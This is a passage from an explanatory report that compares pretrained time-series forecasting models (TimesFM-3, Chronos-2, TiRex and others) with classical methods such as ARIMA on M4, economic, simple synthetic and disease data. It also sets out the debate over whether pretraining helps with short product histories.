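| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Classical average | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
| ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

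With 24 months of history, TimesFM-3's error was 11% below ARIMA's and 5% below that of the classical average. With 48 months, the classical average matched it. Pretraining helped under the same conditions as in the simulation, but the differences were far smaller. Seasonal naive, the best method on the simulated seasonal series with two cycles, was the worst here. Real monthly series often have strong trends and weak seasonality, and copying last year's values handles neither well. The simulation is therefore not evidence that last year's values are always the safe choice for the shop.

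The pretrained models may have benefited from earlier training on M4 data. The documented training data of Chronos-2 include series from M4, but those of TimesFM-3 exclude the M4 monthly series. Shortening the histories does not remove what a model learned from the full series in training. Ebrahim and colleagues did not test whether the differences at 24 months were statistically significant.

With full histories, whose median length is 281 months, TimesFM-3 was about as accurate as the entries ranked fifth to seventh in the 2018 competition, a respectable result for a model that was not fitted to the data. The four best entries, including Smyl's hybrid, beat every pretrained model on this sample.

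The cleanest test on real data used 101 monthly US economic series. Each method used the preceding 240 months to forecast January 2025 to June 2026, a period after the end of TimesFM-3's documented training data. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE at 0.54, followed by TiRex and the classical average at 0.56, while TimesFM-3 scored 0.61. The difference between TimesFM-3 and another method was statistically significant only for seasonal naive. Much of TimesFM-3's deficit came from a few series, such as short-term interest rates, where it extended the 2024 cuts too far. The sample is too small to rank the methods, but pretraining brought no visible advantage on long series that the models could not have memorised.

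The shortest history in each of these experiments is 24 observations, four times the green tea's six. TimesFM-3 groups values into patches of 32, so 24 observations only partly fill one patch, and the tea's six would fill less than a fifth of it. The pretrained models' advantage grows as the history shrinks from 96 months to 24. It may keep growing below 24, but Chronos-2 deteriorates with fewer than about ten observations, so the trend is not a reliable guide to results with six.

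### Straight lines, growth and leading indicators

Tests on very simple series can show what a pretrained model has failed to learn. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 processes such as straight lines, sine waves, exponential growth and pure noise. They gave Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, another pretrained model, 208 observations each and had them forecast the next 48.

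Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai are all reported to lean towards the historical mean. On trends and cycles, an unbiased forecast should fall on the mean's side of the true value about half the time, but Chronos-2's forecasts did so 69% of the time, Toto's 66% and Moirai's 80%. These shares measure how often forecasts are too cautious, but not by how much. On straight lines, Chronos-2's forecasts fell on the mean's side 98% of the time, yet its error was only 1% of the error from forecasting the historical mean.

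Exponential growth was a more serious problem. Chronos-2's forecasts changed from step to step by only about half as much as the true values did. Its error was still 63% below that of repeating the last value, so the forecasts captured some of the growth but underestimated it. Sales of a product that spreads from customer to customer grow in roughly this way at first, and a shop that relied on such a forecast could run short of stock. But no product grows exponentially for long, and nobody can tell from six weeks of sales whether the growth will last, so some caution is reasonable.

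The third weakness concerns covariates that lead the target. Ghoroghchian and colleagues supplied an exact copy of each series as a covariate, shifted so that its past contained the 48 values to be forecast. On random walks, this lowered Chronos-2's error relative to the naive rule only from 1.02 to 0.98. They found a similar result on the Delaware River, where the flow at one gauge lags that at another by about 14 hours. Adding the upstream gauge reduced the error of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters, by 24%, but Chronos-2's by only 6%. However, DLinear started from a higher error, and the two ended almost level, at 6.69 and 6.74.

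Chronos-2 used the same information almost perfectly when it was given as a covariate with known future values, aligned with the target. A forecaster who knows the delay can therefore shift the leading series before entering it. For example, if a shop knows that its café customers try a tea two weeks before they buy it in packets, it could shift the café's sales forward by two weeks to help forecast packet sales, at least for the first two weeks.

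Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponential series more than halved several of its errors on them, so its design does not prevent it from forecasting growth. Fine-tuning it on all 28 processes together reduced its errors only slightly. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture, but acknowledge that longer or different training might help.

### Disease records

Forecasters often have little data on an epidemic, so pretrained models are a natural option. *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation in infectious disease* (Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues) tests five of these models on influenza, respiratory syncytial virus, chickenpox and dengue in several locations, and reports strong accuracy at short horizons. *A comparative study of time series foundation models* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares TimesFM and Moirai with traditional methods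 on hand, foot and mouth disease.

Chu, Szeto and Chung (2026) compared six pretrained models directly with seasonal ARIMA, a classical model, on influenza surveillance data from Hong Kong. Their data cover eleven years, many more seasonal cycles than seasonal ARIMA needed in the simulation. The 2023 data on US hospital admissions, with only one usable season, would be a harder test of what pretraining adds. A pretrained model would also have to compete with Flusion on those data.

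### The dispute over what pretraining is worth

In *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, shako (2026), a pseudonymous forecaster who has worked at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, argues that time series contain too little structure to justify very large models. In March 2026, the best models on fev-bench had errors about a third below seasonal naive, which shako considers too small an improvement for models with millions of parameters trained on millions of series. The best scores there have risen since, but any competent method looks good against seasonal naive. On the full M4 histories, TimesFM-3's error was 29% below seasonal naive, and ARIMA, which is fitted to one series at a time, had an error 28% below it.

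In the same comparison with 24 months of history, the pretrained model TimesFM-3 did better than ARIMA. Its error was 20% below seasonal naive, while ARIMA's was 10% below. The data still have the same structure, but ARIMA can no longer estimate it from the series alone. shako's argument is therefore much stronger for established products than for young ones.

shako accepts that cycles and trends in other series are useful evidence about a new one, but attributes this to selection, since people collect and publish the series that are easy to forecast. There is some support for this. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) estimates that almost half of the training data sets it examined come from processes with daily or weekly cycles. A model with such training may expect regular cycles where a product launch has none. The simulated jumps and growth curves are a partial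 answer, because TimesFM-3 coped with both at short horizons, although its developers also trained it on synthetic series that include level shifts.

Studies that break results down by type of series give mixed results. *It's TIME* (2026), a benchmark, finds that most pretrained models improve more on seasonal naive when series have strong trends, as expected, since seasonal naive ignores trends. On simple, regular series, the weaker pretrained models did not significantly outperform seasonal naive, while the better ones made their largest gains over it. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) notes that independent benchmarks reach more cautious conclusions than the papers that introduce new models, and that the ranking on GIFT-Eval depends strongly on sampling frequency.

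Defenders of pretrained models can reply that forecasting without any fitting is only the starting point, since the models can then be fine-tuned. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) report in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning several pretrained models on a range of data sets consistently improved their accuracy. One young product has far too little data for that, but the shop could fine-tune on the early weeks of its older products. This would produce a global model that had already learned from other data, and the relevant comparison would be with boosted trees or a pooled regression trained on the same launches rather than with ARIMA.

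shako expects a different outcome, in which general-purpose AI agents study each forecasting problem and fit a model to suit it. The simulation gives this idea some backing, since ARIMA with the correct orders beat TimesFM-3 almost every time. An agent could not read the correct form from 24 observations any better than the AICc can. It might infer it from other information, for instance that the numbers are monthly sales of a hot drink in a country with cold winters.
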